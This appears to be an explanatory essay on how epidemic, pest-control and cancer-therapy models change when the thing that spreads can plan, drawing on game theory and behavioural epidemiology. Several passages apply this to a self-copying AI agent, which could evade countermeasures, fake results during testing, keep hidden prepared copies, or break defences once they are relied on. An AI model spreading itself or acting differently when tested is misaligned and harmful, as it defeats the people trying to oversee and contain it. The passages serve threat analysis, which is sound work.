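# Strategic replicators: what happens to epidemic models when the thing that spreads can plan

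## What do epidemic models assume about the thing that spreads?

A replicator is anything that spreads by making copies of itself. Viruses, weeds and computer worms (programs that copy themselves across a network) are replicators, and an AI agent able to copy itself onto new computers would be one too. Richard Dawkins introduced the word in evolutionary biology in the 1970s as a more general term than "gene", and later defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), Dawkins gave replicators the three basic properties of longevity, fecundity and copy-fidelity. None of these involves choice, so something can be an excellent replicator without changing its behavior in response to what anyone does about it.

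Epidemiologists, ecologists and computer scientists use mathematical models to forecast how replicators spread and work out how much vaccinating, trapping or patching would stop them. These models mostly take the replicator's behaviour as given. A strategic replicator chooses its behaviour based on what it expects the defender to do. The defender is whoever tries to slow, contain or eradicate it. Readers need to understand the ordinary models before they can see how a strategic replicator would change a forecast.

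### Three models of infection

Daniel Bernoulli modelled smallpox in 1760, but the central result, that an epidemic needs a certain density of susceptible hosts to start, is more recent. *The Mathematics of Infectious Diseases* (Hethcote, 2000) credits it to papers that Kermack and McKendrick published from 1926.

The models sort hosts into compartments. Let s be the fraction of hosts who are susceptible and i the fraction who are infected. Suppose that everyone meets everyone else at random, and that an infected host makes β contacts per unit of time that are close enough to pass the infection on. β is the transmission rate. Only a fraction s of those contacts land on someone who can still catch the infection, so new infections appear at the rate βsi. If nobody ever recovers, that is the whole model, and its name is SI (susceptible, infected):

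di/dt = βsi

Usually hosts do recover, or somebody finds and cleans them. Call the rate at which this happens μ, the clearance rate, so that an infection lasts 1/μ on average. In the SIS model a cleared host goes straight back to being susceptible, like a computer that its owner has wiped but not patched:

di/dt = βsi − μi

The SIR model keeps this equation for i but moves cleared hosts into a third compartment, r, where they are immune (or dead) and take no further part:

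ds/dt = −βsi,  dr/dt = μi

At the start of an outbreak nearly everyone is susceptible, so s is close to 1 and both SIS and SIR reduce to di/dt ≈ (β − μ)i. Infections then grow exponentially if β exceeds μ and shrink if it doesn't. An infected host makes β effective contacts per unit of time for an average period of 1/μ, so it causes an average of β/μ new infections when all other hosts are susceptible. This average is called the basic reproduction number, R0, and the epidemic threshold is R0 = 1.

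The two models differ in their long-term behavior. An SIS infection above the threshold settles at the level where each case causes one new case on average. This happens when s = 1/R0, so a fraction 1 − 1/R0 of hosts stays infected indefinitely, which is two thirds when R0 = 3. An SIR infection dies out because it depletes its susceptible hosts. For R0 = 3, Hethcote's formulas give about 30% of hosts infected at the peak and about 6% never infected.

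The defender can also push s below 1/R0 in advance by immunising people until the immune share exceeds 1 − 1/R0. Hethcote's estimates of R0 are about 16 for measles and 5 for smallpox, so the critical shares are 94% and 80%. He calls these crude, ballpark figures, but they suggest that smallpox should have been easier to stop this way. The last natural case of smallpox was in Somalia in 1977, while measles still circulates.

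The simple theory has earned some trust, but it has acknowledged limits. It is a mean-field model, which tracks population fractions and assumes random mixing. In *Epidemic processes in complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues (2014) review models that replace random mixing with a network of contacts, where a few hosts may have very many links. They also stress the role of chance. When only a handful of hosts carry the infection, all of them may recover before passing it on, even if R0 is above 1. In the simplest random version of the model, an outbreak that starts from a single case dies out with probability 1/R0, or one in three when R0 = 3. With five independent cases, the probability falls to about one in 243. Both refinements matter a good deal in practice, but neither requires the infection to behave differently.

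### The same equation with goats

Ecologists came to a very similar model by another road. A population of size p that grows at rate r when small, and levels off at a carrying capacity K, follows the logistic equation. Add hunting or trapping, and the lecture note *Constant effort harvesting model* gives:

dp/dt = rp(1 − p/K) − qEp

Here E is the hunters' effort and q is "catchability", the share of the population that one unit of effort removes per unit of time. The population settles at K(1 − qE/r) and dies out once qE reaches r. Replacing p with i, K with 1, r with β and qE with μ gives exactly the SIS model, including its threshold.

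One assumption is easier to see in the ecological version, where catchability is constant, so a day's hunting removes the same share of ten animals as of ten thousand. In *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, Bomford and O'Brien (2020) give as their first condition for eradication that removal must outpace population growth at all densities. They explain that real campaigns often fail to meet this condition because the last few animals are very hard to find. On Raoul Island in New Zealand, which covers under 3,000 hectares, removing the last feral goat took 1,000 hunter days.

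### What an intervention is allowed to change

In all these models, a countermeasure works by changing a number. Vaccination lowers s, quarantine lowers β, treatment or disk-cleaning raises μ, and more hunters raise E. The modeller then runs the equations with the new number and everything else unchanged, including the replicator's behaviour.

Suppose that R0 = 3, so the critical share is 67%, and that a defender immunises 75% of hosts. Each infected host still makes three effective contacts, but only a quarter of them are with hosts that can catch the infection, so each infection causes an average of 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 new ones. The outbreak dies out as a hundred infections lead to 75, then to 56, and after ten rounds to about six.

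Now suppose the replicator finds another way in that works on one in five protected hosts, so the protection is only 80% effective. The campaign still covers 75% of hosts, but the share that can't be infected falls to 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, and each infection causes an average of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 new ones. After ten rounds, the hundred infections have become about 620, as long as susceptible hosts remain plentiful.

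Epidemiologists routinely deal with imperfect vaccines. *Herd Immunity*, by Fine, Eames and Heymann, corrects for them by dividing the critical share of hosts by the effectiveness of the protection. In its example, that gives 0.67/0.8, or about 83% of hosts, and if effectiveness drops below 67%, even immunising everybody is not enough. But the correction assumes that effectiveness is a fixed quantity, which the defender can measure and plan around. That assumption fails if effectiveness drops *because* the defender acted. If v is the share of hosts immunised and ε is effectiveness, the ordinary forecast is R = R0(1 − vε), with ε held constant. If the replicator adjusts, ε depends on v, and we can learn very little about how from data collected before the campaign, when there was no protection for the replicator to get round.

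A missed forecast is not in itself evidence of this, though. In 2000 Hethcote thought polio would probably soon be gone worldwide. In 2011 Fine and colleagues reported that the thresholds had been hard to reach in parts of Asia and Africa, and that the standard oral vaccine gave low levels of protection in India. A low ε explains that difficulty well enough without any change in the virus's behaviour.

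### Five kinds of replicator

How far the fixed-conduct assumption misleads depends on what sort of replicator one has.

A **fixed** replicator does the same thing whatever the defender does. Many computer worms are fixed replicators. Li and Knickerbocker, in *Functional Similarities between Computer Worms and Biological Pathogens*, observe that most worms pick their next target by chance, for instance by generating network addresses at random. They also describe CodeRedII, a worm that lay dormant for 24 hours after infecting a machine, which made the original infection harder to trace. This delay was built into the worm's design and was the same whether or not anybody was looking.

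A **conditionally responding** replicator follows a rule that was already in place. Animals that survive a cull often breed faster because each has more food, and Bomford and O'Brien report that the goats on Raoul Island doubled their birth rate in this way. This can have a large effect on a campaign, but a modeller who knows the rule can write it into the equations. Logistic growth already includes such a rule, since the population grows faster per head when numbers are low.

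A countermeasure against an **evolving** replicator changes which variants leave copies, even if no individual changes its behaviour. If trap-shyness is heritable, trapping removes the bold animals and leaves a population that traps cannot clear. Influenza's changing proteins are another example.

A **learning** replicator changes its behaviour in response to experience. The Raoul Island goats also belong in this category, because the survivors of each annual cull in the 12-year campaign learnt to avoid hunters and dogs.

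Finally, a **planning** replicator acts on what it expects the defender to do. This is a strategic replicator in the full sense. The goats had to meet some hunters before they could learn to avoid them, but a planner might not need to.

Whether something counts as a planner can depend on where one draws its boundary. Li and Knickerbocker describe how a worm's author could look at the signatures defenders use to recognise the worm and send out altered versions that no longer match. The worm is a fixed replicator on its own but a planning one when its author is included, although the author does the planning and it reaches the copies only through updates.

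An AI agent that copied itself between computers would spread like a computer worm, but each copy could also do the planning that a worm's author does. Experiments with AI worms have begun to test how much of that planning current systems can do.

### Four abilities and where they enter the equations

Four abilities are at issue, and a replicator may have some without the others.

*Responding* is changing one's conduct after observing a countermeasure. It turns β, μ or ε from constants into functions of what the defender does.

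*Hiding* is lowering the chance of detection, and it usually has a drawback. Li and Knickerbocker note that a worm which makes fewer connections may evade detectors that look for frequent ones, but it also spreads more slowly. Hiding can still benefit the replicator. Suppose one has β = 3 and μ = 1 per week, and hiding halves transmission to 1.5 but cuts clearance to 0.25 because defenders find so few of the infected hosts. Its initial growth rate, β − μ, falls from 2 to 1.25, which makes it look like a milder problem on a chart of case numbers. But its reproduction number, β/μ, rises from 3 to 6, and the share of hosts that the defender must immunise rises from 67% to 83%.

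*Coordinating* means that what one copy does depends on what other copies do or know. The standard models can't represent this because they treat infected hosts as interchangeable and independent. Infected hosts are no longer independent if one copy runs into a new defence and warns the rest.

*Planning* means choosing an action now for its expected consequences later, including the defender's response. Current rates of spread then depend on the control measures the planner expects. For example, it might avoid infecting easy hosts because a visible outbreak would prompt a clean-up.

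### A small game

Game theory is the natural tool when each side's best action depends on the other's. Epidemiologists already use it, but in the work that Fine and colleagues mention, the players are only people deciding whether to get vaccinated. A model of a strategic replicator has to treat the thing that spreads as a player too.

Go back to the defender with R0 = 3 and enough supplies to protect 75% of hosts. Suppose there are two products. The narrow one is perfect against the replicator's usual route and 80% effective against the new one. The broad one is about 93% effective against the usual route and 91% against the new. The table gives the resulting reproduction number, which the replicator wants high and the defender wants low. (The figures are invented for illustration.)

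| | Replicator keeps to the usual route | Replicator takes the new route |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender uses narrow protection** | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| **Defender uses broad protection** | 0.9 | 0.95 |

A *best response* is the action that serves a player best, given what the other player does. If the replicator always used its usual route, the defender's best response would be the narrow product, since 0.75 is lower than 0.9. A defender following an ordinary epidemic model, fitted to past outbreaks, would choose the narrow product for this reason. But the replicator's best response to that choice is to take the new route, and the outbreak then grows.

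In a game where one side's loss is the other's gain, a *saddle point* is a pair of strategies where neither side gains by switching alone. Here the pair is broad protection and the new route, which gives a reproduction number of 0.95, so the outbreak slowly dies out. If the replicator went back to its usual route, the number would fall to 0.9, and if the defender switched to the narrow product, it would rise to 1.2.

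In a *leader-follower game* (also called a Stackelberg game), one side commits first and the other reacts. Defenders often have to lead, because a vaccination campaign or a software patch is public and slow to reverse. A sensible leader rates each option by the reply it will provoke, so it rates the narrow product at 1.2 and the broad one at 0.95. The answer is the same as before, because the order of moves doesn't matter when a game has a saddle point.

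Without a saddle point, the order in which the players commit can decide whether the outbreak grows. Suppose the broad product is a little worse against the usual route, so that the 0.9 in the table becomes 1.1. No cell is then a saddle point (one exists only if the players may choose at random, with suitable odds). If the defender must commit first, it can do no better than 1.1 and the outbreak grows, whereas a replicator that must commit first can get at most 0.95 and dies out.

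## Is evolving around a countermeasure the same as anticipating it?

Unlike the two players in the vaccination game, an evolving replicator can't work out what its opponent will do. It may still arrive at the best response to a countermeasure, but only after the countermeasure has killed off the variants that lacked that response. Cancer researchers have worked out in some detail what a defender can gain from this delay, because tumours often evolve resistance to a drug within months.

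### The physician leads and the tumour follows

Staňková, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Cancer Treatment Using Game Theory*, describe therapy as a game between a physician and a patient's cancer cells. They argue that the physician has the advantage of always moving first, which makes this a leader-follower game, and of being the only player who can look ahead. Cancer cells inherit their strategies, and they divide or die according to current conditions. A few cells may have traits that confer resistance before treatment begins, but selection doesn't favour those traits for resisting the drug until the drug arrives.

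A physician who takes advantage of moving first picks the treatment that will work best once the tumour has evolved in response. The result is at least as good for the physician as the Nash equilibrium (the equivalent of a saddle point for games in which one side's loss isn't always the other's gain), because the physician could always choose the Nash treatment and get the Nash result.

Staňková and colleagues think that standard practice wastes this advantage. Oncologists usually treat metastatic cancer with the highest dose the patient can tolerate and repeat it until the tumour starts growing again. Because each cycle is identical, cells that adapt to one have also adapted to the next. A physician who changes drugs only after the tumour has progressed is reacting to the tumour, which "leads" without planning anything. They compare this approach to a dog that chases a squirrel directly,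 whereas a coyote runs to the tree where the squirrel is heading.

The paper also suggests testing a tumour with short pulses of different drugs. The fall in a blood marker after each pulse shows roughly how many cells that drug can kill, and the physician uses the results to design the main treatment. This works because cancer cells can't deliberately fake their response. A planning replicator that recognised a test could sacrifice some copies to make a useless countermeasure look effective.

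### How much does leading gain?

Salvioli, Garjani and colleagues (2024) turn the argument into equations in *Stackelberg Evolutionary Games of Cancer Treatment*. Their model tumour contains sensitive and resistant cells, which compete for room. The resistant cells have a level of resistance u that can rise or fall. At dose m, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (the most a patient can tolerate), the drug kills resistant cells at the rate m/(k + bu), where k is innate resistance and b is the benefit of each extra unit of u. Resistance also reduces the cells' growth rate by the factor e^(−gu). At each moment u moves in whichever direction would make a resistant cell multiply faster under the present dose. It stops where a little more resistance would reduce growth as much as it reduced killing by the drug.

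The physician chooses m to maximise a stand-in for the patient's quality of life:

Q = Qmax − c₁(x/K)² − c₂u² − c₃m²

Here x is the total number of cancer cells, K is the maximum number the body could hold, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the weights on tumour size, resistance and toxicity. The model applies to cancers that a constant dose can't cure but can hold below 70% of K.

Salvioli and colleagues compare three physicians. One always gives the maximum dose. Another foresees how the dose will change the number of cells but takes their resistance as given, and adjusts until dose and resistance settle at the Nash equilibrium. The last also foresees how resistance will evolve. Solving the equations with the parameters of the paper's main example (c₁ = 0.5, c₂ = c₃ = 0.25, Qmax = 1) gives:

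| Physician | Dose m | Resistance u | Tumour size x/K | Quality of life Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the maximum dose | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.391 |
| Foresees cell numbers only | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.453 |
| Foresees evolution too | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.457 |

The ranking supports the argument, but nearly all of the improvement comes from giving up the maximum dose. Foreseeing evolution adds less than 1% to Q and leaves the patient with the largest tumour of the three, at the edge of progression. Salvioli and colleagues acknowledge this risk but say the physician could raise the dose slightly if the tumour grew. This small gain also depends on counting resistance as a harm in itself, because with c₂ = 0 the second and third physicians choose the same dose. However, the model compares only constant doses, so it leaves out anything a physician might gain by varying treatment over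 time.

It also assumes that the physician knows where evolution will settle, but there may be several stable end points. *Evolutionarily Stable Stackelberg Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2026) offers a way for the leader, here the physician, to plan for either the best or the worst of them. To count as stable, an end point must be one that mutants can't invade, which is a stricter test than being a best response.

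The clinical evidence concerns a simpler scheme that switches a drug on and off. Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, tried it in men whose metastatic prostate cancer had stopped responding to castration. Each man took abiraterone, which blocks testosterone production, until his level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA, a blood marker of tumour size) had halved. He then stopped, and restarted when his PSA returned to its original level. The idea is that resistance also handicaps a cell, so sensitive cells outcompete resistant ones during the breaks and the drug keeps working.

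Seventeen men followed this adaptive scheme and 16 took the drug continuously. The median time to progression was 33.5 months in the adaptive group and 14.3 months in the continuous group, and median survival was 58.5 and 31.3 months, although the men in the adaptive group were off the drug for an average of 46% of the time. Four of them were still cycling on and off the drug without progression after 53 to 70 months.

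These are big differences, but the study was small and not randomised. The researchers used hospital charts to find the comparison group, 16 men who had chosen continuous treatment. Mistry (2021), in *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial*, criticised an earlier report on the first 11 patients for omitting known predictors of progression, such as lactate dehydrogenase and haemoglobin, and advised patients to stay on continuous dosing until there was a proper randomised trial. In the 2022 report, the groups' PSA levels and tumour grades did not differ significantly, but the table of patient characteristics still omits the predictors Mistry named.

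An earlier randomised trial of intermittent hormone therapy is less encouraging. In men whose cancer still responded to castration, it found neither intermittent nor continuous treatment superior. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the eight months of continuous treatment at the start, which in their simulations nearly wiped out the sensitive cells that the method depends on. They may be right, but they proposed this explanation after the result was known. A randomised comparison of adaptive and continuous treatment is now in follow-up, according to ANZUP's *ANZadapt* page, which gives no results.

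The evidence that a physician can benefit from leading is promising but not settled. According to *Adaptive therapy and its challenges* (Wu, Strobl and Scott, 2026), the method also has biological preconditions, including that sensitive and resistant cells compete and that treatment does not push sensitive cells into a lasting drug-tolerant state.

### Two drugs and a billion cells

The value of moving first is easier to see when the defender has two drugs. Suppose a tumour has 10⁹ cells, of which one in 10⁶ resists drug A and, independently, one in 10⁶ resists drug B. Drug A leaves about 1,000 cells. If the physician then gives B immediately, the expected number of survivors is 1,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.001, so the treatment eradicates the tumour about 999 times in 1,000.

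If the physician instead waits for the tumour to grow back before switching to B, the 1,000 survivors need about 20 doublings to reach 10⁹ cells again. All of their descendants resist A, and if one in a million also resists B, there are now about 1,000 cells that neither drug can kill. The drugs and mutation rates are the same as before, but the delay lets the A-resistant cells multiply enough to produce cells that also resist B before B is given.

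A replicator that foresaw both drugs would not need a delay between them. It could make a few doubly resistant copies before treatment, and these would survive however quickly B followed A. Evolution cannot prepare this way, because double resistance gives a cell no advantage before treatment. It arises only by chance, in an expected 0.001 cells. If it slows growth, selection removes it, whereas a planner could accept slower growth in order to survive the drugs later.

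The number of prepared copies a replicator needs depends on how likely each copy's line of descent is to last. Bozic, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of cancer in response to targeted combination therapy*, estimate that melanoma cells divide at a rate of 0.14 per day and die at 0.13. A single cell's line of descent then has only a 1 − 0.13/0.14 = 7% chance of lasting. Ten prepared cells would all die out almost half the time, but with 60 the chance of that falls to about 1%. No ordinary scan or blood test would pick out 60 cells in a billion. A replicator with R0 = 3 could keep the risk of extinction that low with five copies.

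Resistance to A and resistance to B are independent in the example, which helps the physician. In a model by Bozic and colleagues, the expected number of doubly resistant cells in a tumour of M cells is about M·n₁·n₂·μ² if n₁ mutations defeat only the first drug, n₂ defeat only the second and none defeats both. Here μ is the expected share of cells carrying any particular mutation. If n₁₂ mutations defeat both drugs, the number is about M·n₁₂·μ, which is far larger because μ is tiny and is not squared. For a patient with 1.3 billion cancer cells, the chance that two drugs fail in this model is 0.2% if no mutation defeats both and 83% if just one does. A planner preparing for both drugs would look first for such a shared weakness.

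Bozic and colleagues also find that giving two drugs together works much better than giving them in sequence. In *Evolutionary rescue model informs strategies for driving cancer cell populations to extinction*, Dabi, Brown and colleagues (2026) simulate about a million cells and find that the combination beats even a well-timed sequence, unless some mutations protect against both drugs, in which case the sequence does better. The sequence works much less well if the second drug comes too early, while the population is still large, or too late, after resistant cells have rebuilt it.

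Doctors have exploited this window in acute lymphoblastic leukaemia. *Harnessing the extinction vortex against acute lymphoblastic leukemia* reports that long-term remission rose from under 10% of patients in 1962–1966 to over 90% in 2000–2017, and attributes part of the improvement to switching treatments before resistance can evolve. New drugs and drug combinations also contributed. Such a window exists only because the leukaemia can't start adapting to the next drug until it is exposed to it.

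### Is biology blind?

Staňková and colleagues say that cancer cells can't adapt to future conditions that differ from current or prior ones. The word "prior" is important because a lineage that has met the same change many times may have evolved a rule that deals with it in advance.

Some viruses that infect bacteria have such a rule. After entering a cell, they can either multiply and burst it or insert their genes into its DNA and lie dormant. Erez and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2017 that one of these viruses makes infected cells release a signal, a six-amino-acid peptide that the researchers named arbitrium. When the peptide builds up, later viruses more often go dormant. This makes sense because a lot of peptide means a lot of recent infections and probably few hosts left. The virus follows this cue even when it is false, although the response looks very much like planning. The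 researchers got the same response by adding synthetic peptide with no earlier infections.

HIV can persist in a latent state in resting immune cells, where it makes few or no new viruses and standard drugs don't act on it. In 2003 Siliciano and colleagues measured how fast this reservoir of infected cells decays in patients on effective treatment and found a half-life of about 44 months. At that rate, a reservoir of a million cells would take 20 halvings, or roughly 73 years, to disappear. Latency may have evolved as a strategy, or it may be a side effect of infecting cells that later enter a resting state, but it existed before the drugs did, so it didn't evolve in response to them.

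The malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax* leaves dormant forms in the liver, which cause relapses weeks or months later. In a trial published in 2015, Robinson and colleagues treated just over 500 children in Papua New Guinea for malaria in the blood, and gave half of them a drug that also kills the liver forms. They concluded that relapses accounted for about four in five later *vivax* infections. The dormant forms were in place before treatment started, so evolved behaviour can amount to preparing for a countermeasure before it is first used against an infection.

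Dormancy probably spread because it carried the parasite through seasons with few mosquitoes. It also carries the parasite through a course of blood-stage drugs, but only by chance, because the new danger resembles the old one. Once researchers understood how dormancy worked, they could attack the liver forms directly, and the parasite had no other defense.

Animals that learn adapt more quickly. A rat that falls ill after eating something new will avoid that taste afterwards, which is why fast poisons often leave a population of bait-shy survivors. In 1967, Smith and Roll tested how soon the illness must follow the taste by letting rats drink sweetened water and then making them ill with X-rays. The rats still learnt to avoid the taste when the X-rays came six hours later, but not a day later. Warfarin, which pest controllers adopted around 1950, takes days to make a rat ill, so the rat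 has little chance of connecting the illness with the bait. Rats in Scotland had nevertheless evolved resistance to it by 1958.

Trapping can have a similar effect on predators, if those that escape a trap become harder to catch. But it is hard to show that learning is responsible in any one case. In 2005 Russell and colleagues described releasing a single rat on a rat-free island in New Zealand, where rats prey on seabirds and their eggs. The rat evaded capture for 18 weeks, during which it swam 400 metres to another island. It may have learnt about traps, or it may just have been cautious and well fed. The feral goats of Raoul Island are a clearer case of learning.

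### What foresight adds

A defender benefits greatly from the time a replicator takes to adapt. In an invented example, trappers hunt 1,000 animals that don't breed, and each season they catch half of the unwary ones but only 5% of the wary. If the animals never learn, about one is left after ten seasons. If every survivor of the first season becomes wary, 315 are left. If all of them foresee the traps and are wary from the start, 599 are left. Learning saves more animals here than foresight adds, because the animals go only one season before they learn. With a countermeasure that kills nearly everything at the first use, like drug A, very few survive to learn, and most of the difference comes from having prepared.

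Foresight can also make a replicator's past behaviour, even when accurately recorded, a misleading guide to what it will do next. A physician can estimate a tumour's best-response curve because the cells' response to a drug doesn't depend on what the physician intends to do next. A replicator that can plan also responds to what it expects the defender to do, so it might leave a defence alone during testing and break it only once the defender relies on it.

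Going first is then no longer a clear advantage. Announcing a two-drug plan makes no difference against a tumour, but it gives a planner the chance to prepare, so the defender may do better to keep the second drug hidden. Secrecy offers limited protection, however. If the defender will use two drugs out of ten that the planner knows about, there are 45 possible pairs. A planner that can prepare for any of them could keep 60 copies ready for each pair, or 2,700 copies in a billion. The defender would need a countermeasure that the planner didn't know about or couldn't prepare for.

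## What happens to forecasts when the hosts change their behaviour?

People, unlike tumours, can look ahead. When they see an epidemic coming, they may stay at home, buy masks, and get vaccinated or decide not to. These choices change how fast an infection spreads, even if the infection itself is a fixed replicator. Behavioural epidemiology, which studies this feedback, is the best-developed theory of spread among agents who respond, although those agents are the hosts rather than the thing that spreads.

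Classical epidemic models leave out the feedback between disease and behaviour. According to *Coupled Contagion Dynamics of Fear and Disease*, people in these models continue mixing "as if no epidemic were under way". That assumption may be reasonable for the common cold, but it fails for a lethal infection such as HIV, where people may have fewer sexual partners as the infection becomes more common.

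### A transmission rate that depends on policy

Economists know this problem as the Lucas critique. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that a relation fitted under one policy need not hold under another, because the policy is one of the things people were responding to. Suppose unemployment in a country has always been low when inflation was high, and the government tries to create jobs by raising inflation. If firms used to hire because they mistook rising prices for rising demand, the relation will break down once they learn to expect the inflation.

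The usual remedy is to build the model on quantities that stay the same when the policy changes. Thomas Sargent calls these "deep parameters" and gives preferences and technologies as examples, according to *Fiscal policies in the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina*. That paper accepts that its own forecasting model may be open to the critique.

The transmission rate β depends partly on people's choices, because it is the number of contacts a person makes each day multiplied by the chance that a contact passes the infection on. Suppose people normally make 12 contacts a day, the chance is 5% and an infection lasts five days. Then R0 = 12 × 0.05 × 5 = 3. If news of the outbreak leads everyone to cut back to eight contacts a day, a forecaster who fits an ordinary model to the case counts will get a reproduction number of 2 and conclude that a campaign immunising 60% of people would bring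 it down to 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. But if the campaign reassures people enough that they go back to 12 contacts, the true figure is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, and the outbreak grows.

The replicator also reached 1.2 in the vaccination game, by finding a new route, but here the infection has done nothing. A forecaster who saw only the case counts could not tell the two failures apart.

Comparing places with different policies does not solve the problem. The Cleveland Fed's *Modeling Behavioral Responses to COVID-19* points out that people who fear a virus will avoid it whether or not the government tells them to. Researchers who compare infection rates under strict and loose lockdowns can therefore attribute to the lockdown a reduction that private caution caused.

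### How people trade contacts against risk

*Adaptive human behavior in epidemiological models* (Fenichel, Castillo-Chavez and colleagues, 2011) models how people choose their contacts. People value contact with others and accept some risk of disease to get it. Each person picks the contact rate that best balances the expected benefits and risks over a planning period. These rates determine how many people become infected, which changes the risk, and everyone then chooses again.

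The people in such models plan ahead, but their forecasts needn't be accurate. In *Asymptomatic individuals can increase the final epidemic size under adaptive human behavior*, for example, each person assumes that the current mix of healthy and infected people, and everyone's current contact rates, will last for the whole planning period.

A simpler version of the trade-off can be solved by hand. Arthur, Jones and colleagues, in *Adaptive social contact rates induce complex dynamics during epidemics*, assume that people have a target number of contacts and that the penalty for departing from it grows with the square of the distance. Take a target of 12 a day, so that making c contacts costs (12 − c)² units of wellbeing, and let an infection cost 8,000 units. If a share i of the population is infected, c contacts bring an expected daily loss from infection of about c × 0.05 × i × 8,000 =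 400ci. The total cost, (12 − c)² + 400ci, is lowest when

c = 12 − 200i

In this invented example, people make 10 contacts a day when 1% of the population is infected and 8 when 2% is. With a 5% chance of transmission per contact and five-day infections, each case causes cs/4 new ones, where c is the number of daily contacts and s is the susceptible share of the population. Early in the epidemic s is close to 1, so growth stops when c falls to about 4, which happens when nearly 4% of people are infected. The ordinary SIR model with R0 = 3 predicts a peak of about 30% infected.

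After the peak, immunity builds up and people gradually resume their contacts. The epidemic doesn't end until fewer than a third of the population remain susceptible, because otherwise it would start growing again once contacts returned to normal. By the end of the simulation, a little over 70% of the population have been infected, compared with 94% in the ordinary model. Caution greatly lowers the peak and spreads the cases over a longer time, but prevents only about a quarter of the infections.

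Fenichel and colleagues conclude that adaptive behaviour changes how one should estimate and interpret a model's parameters, as well as the predicted course of the epidemic. A reproduction number fitted to an epidemic in progress reflects both the biology of the infection and the contacts people chose while the data came in. If each case is causing one new case, for example, people may be making four contacts a day with a 5% chance of transmission per contact, or two with a 10% chance. Case counts alone don't distinguish these scenarios, which statisticians call an identification problem. If everyone goes back to 12 contacts a day, the reproduction number rises to 3 in the first scenario and 6 in the second.

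*The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* reports that models without behavioural change underestimate R0 yet overestimate the share of people who are eventually infected. In the example above, a forecaster who mistakes an R0 of 3 for 2 will predict that 80% of people catch the infection, the ordinary SIR result for R0 = 2. The true total is a little over 70%. In the fixed model, only a shortage of susceptible hosts can slow the epidemic, so fitting the observed slowdown requires a great many infections.

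Direct measurements of behaviour can help. *Accounting for behavioral responses during a flu epidemic using home television viewing* uses time spent watching television at home to estimate how much people avoided others. Removing this behavioural response from the fitted model more than quadrupled projected new cases by day 41, while doubling the response halved cumulative cases. Both figures depend on the model being right, because neither scenario occurred.

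### Why voluntary vaccination stops short

People take fewer precautions as a disease becomes rarer, which makes it harder to eradicate. *Disease Eradication* (Geoffard and Philipson, 1995) studies this problem when people decide for themselves whether to buy a vaccine, and *Economic Epidemiology and Infectious Diseases* (Philipson, 1999) sets out the argument. If the vaccine has any price above zero, it is no longer worth buying once the disease is rare enough. A disease on its way to extinction would have to pass through that level, after which newborn children would go unvaccinated and the susceptible share of the population would rise. With R0 above 1, the infection would then start to grow again, so voluntary purchases of the vaccine could not eradicate it.

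The argument does not depend on whether one company or many sell the vaccine, or on whether buyers look ahead. It can still apply if the vaccine is free, because getting vaccinated may take time, cause discomfort or carry a small medical risk.

In *Vaccination and the theory of games*, Bauch and Earn (2004) ask what level vaccine uptake settles at when parents weigh the risks of a vaccine against those of infection. The answer can be found by counting births. Suppose an infection has R0 = 3 and gives lasting immunity, a perfect vaccine is given at birth, and the population has equal numbers of births and deaths. While the infection persists at a steady level, each case causes exactly one more, so one third of the population is susceptible. If susceptible and immune people die at the same rate, a third of those who die have never been infected or vaccinated. So about 33 of every 100 children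 born will never be infected or vaccinated. The rest are either vaccinated or catch the infection.

| Vaccinated, per 100 births | Unvaccinated | Eventually infected | Lifetime risk if unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 66.7 | 67% |
| 50 | 50 | 16.7 | 33% |
| 60 | 40 | 6.7 | 17% |
| 65 | 35 | 1.7 | 5% |
| 66 | 34 | 0.7 | 2% |
| 66.7 | 33.3 | 0 | 0% |

If a share p of children is vaccinated, the lifetime risk for the others is 1 − 1/(R0(1 − p)). Let r be the cost of vaccination as a fraction of the cost of infection. Parents gain by vaccinating while the lifetime risk exceeds r and by refusing when it is below r, so uptake settles where the two are equal:

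p = 1 − 1/(R0(1 − r))

If parents think vaccination is 2% as bad as infection, the Nash equilibrium is an uptake of 66%, just below the 66.7% needed for eradication. If a scare convinces them that it is 30% as bad, uptake falls to 52%, and if they think it is more than two thirds as bad, nobody vaccinates. Bauch and Earn also find that coverage is hard to restore after a scare, even when people come to see the vaccine as much less risky.

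Voluntary vaccination at 66% coverage prevents 99% of infections, so falling short of the 66.7% needed to eliminate the disease causes little extra illness. But the disease never disappears, and the families must go on vaccinating forever.

The same incentives affect public programmes. Philipson argues that compulsory vaccination of some people reduces demand among everyone else. In the example, if a government vaccinated 40% of children by law, voluntary uptake would fall from 66% of all births to 26%, leaving the total unchanged. The law would raise the total only if it covered more than 66%.

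Smallpox was eradicated even though many places relied on voluntary vaccination. *Social Contact Networks and Disease Eradicability under Voluntary Vaccination* suggests one reason why the simple model may be too pessimistic. People respond to infections among those they know, and if each person has few contacts, vaccination around each case can contain the disease. In *Ebola could be eradicated through voluntary vaccination*, Brettin, Rossi–Goldthorpe and colleagues (2018) find that self-interested uptake of an Ebola vaccine would fall "negligibly short" of herd immunity, and think public education could close the gap. In *Herd immunity and a vaccination game*, Lim and Zhang (2020) ran a laboratory game with real participants, and voluntary uptake reached the required level. In all these settings people have less incentive to vaccinate near eradication, but whether the loss is large enough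 to matter depends on how local the infection is and how cheap the last vaccinations are.

### Plateaus and waves

People who respond to current danger can also hold an epidemic at a roughly constant level. Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, modelled a population that cuts its contacts when daily deaths rise and resumes them when deaths fall. If δ is the number of deaths per day, transmission in their model is the normal rate divided by

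1 + (δ/δc)^k

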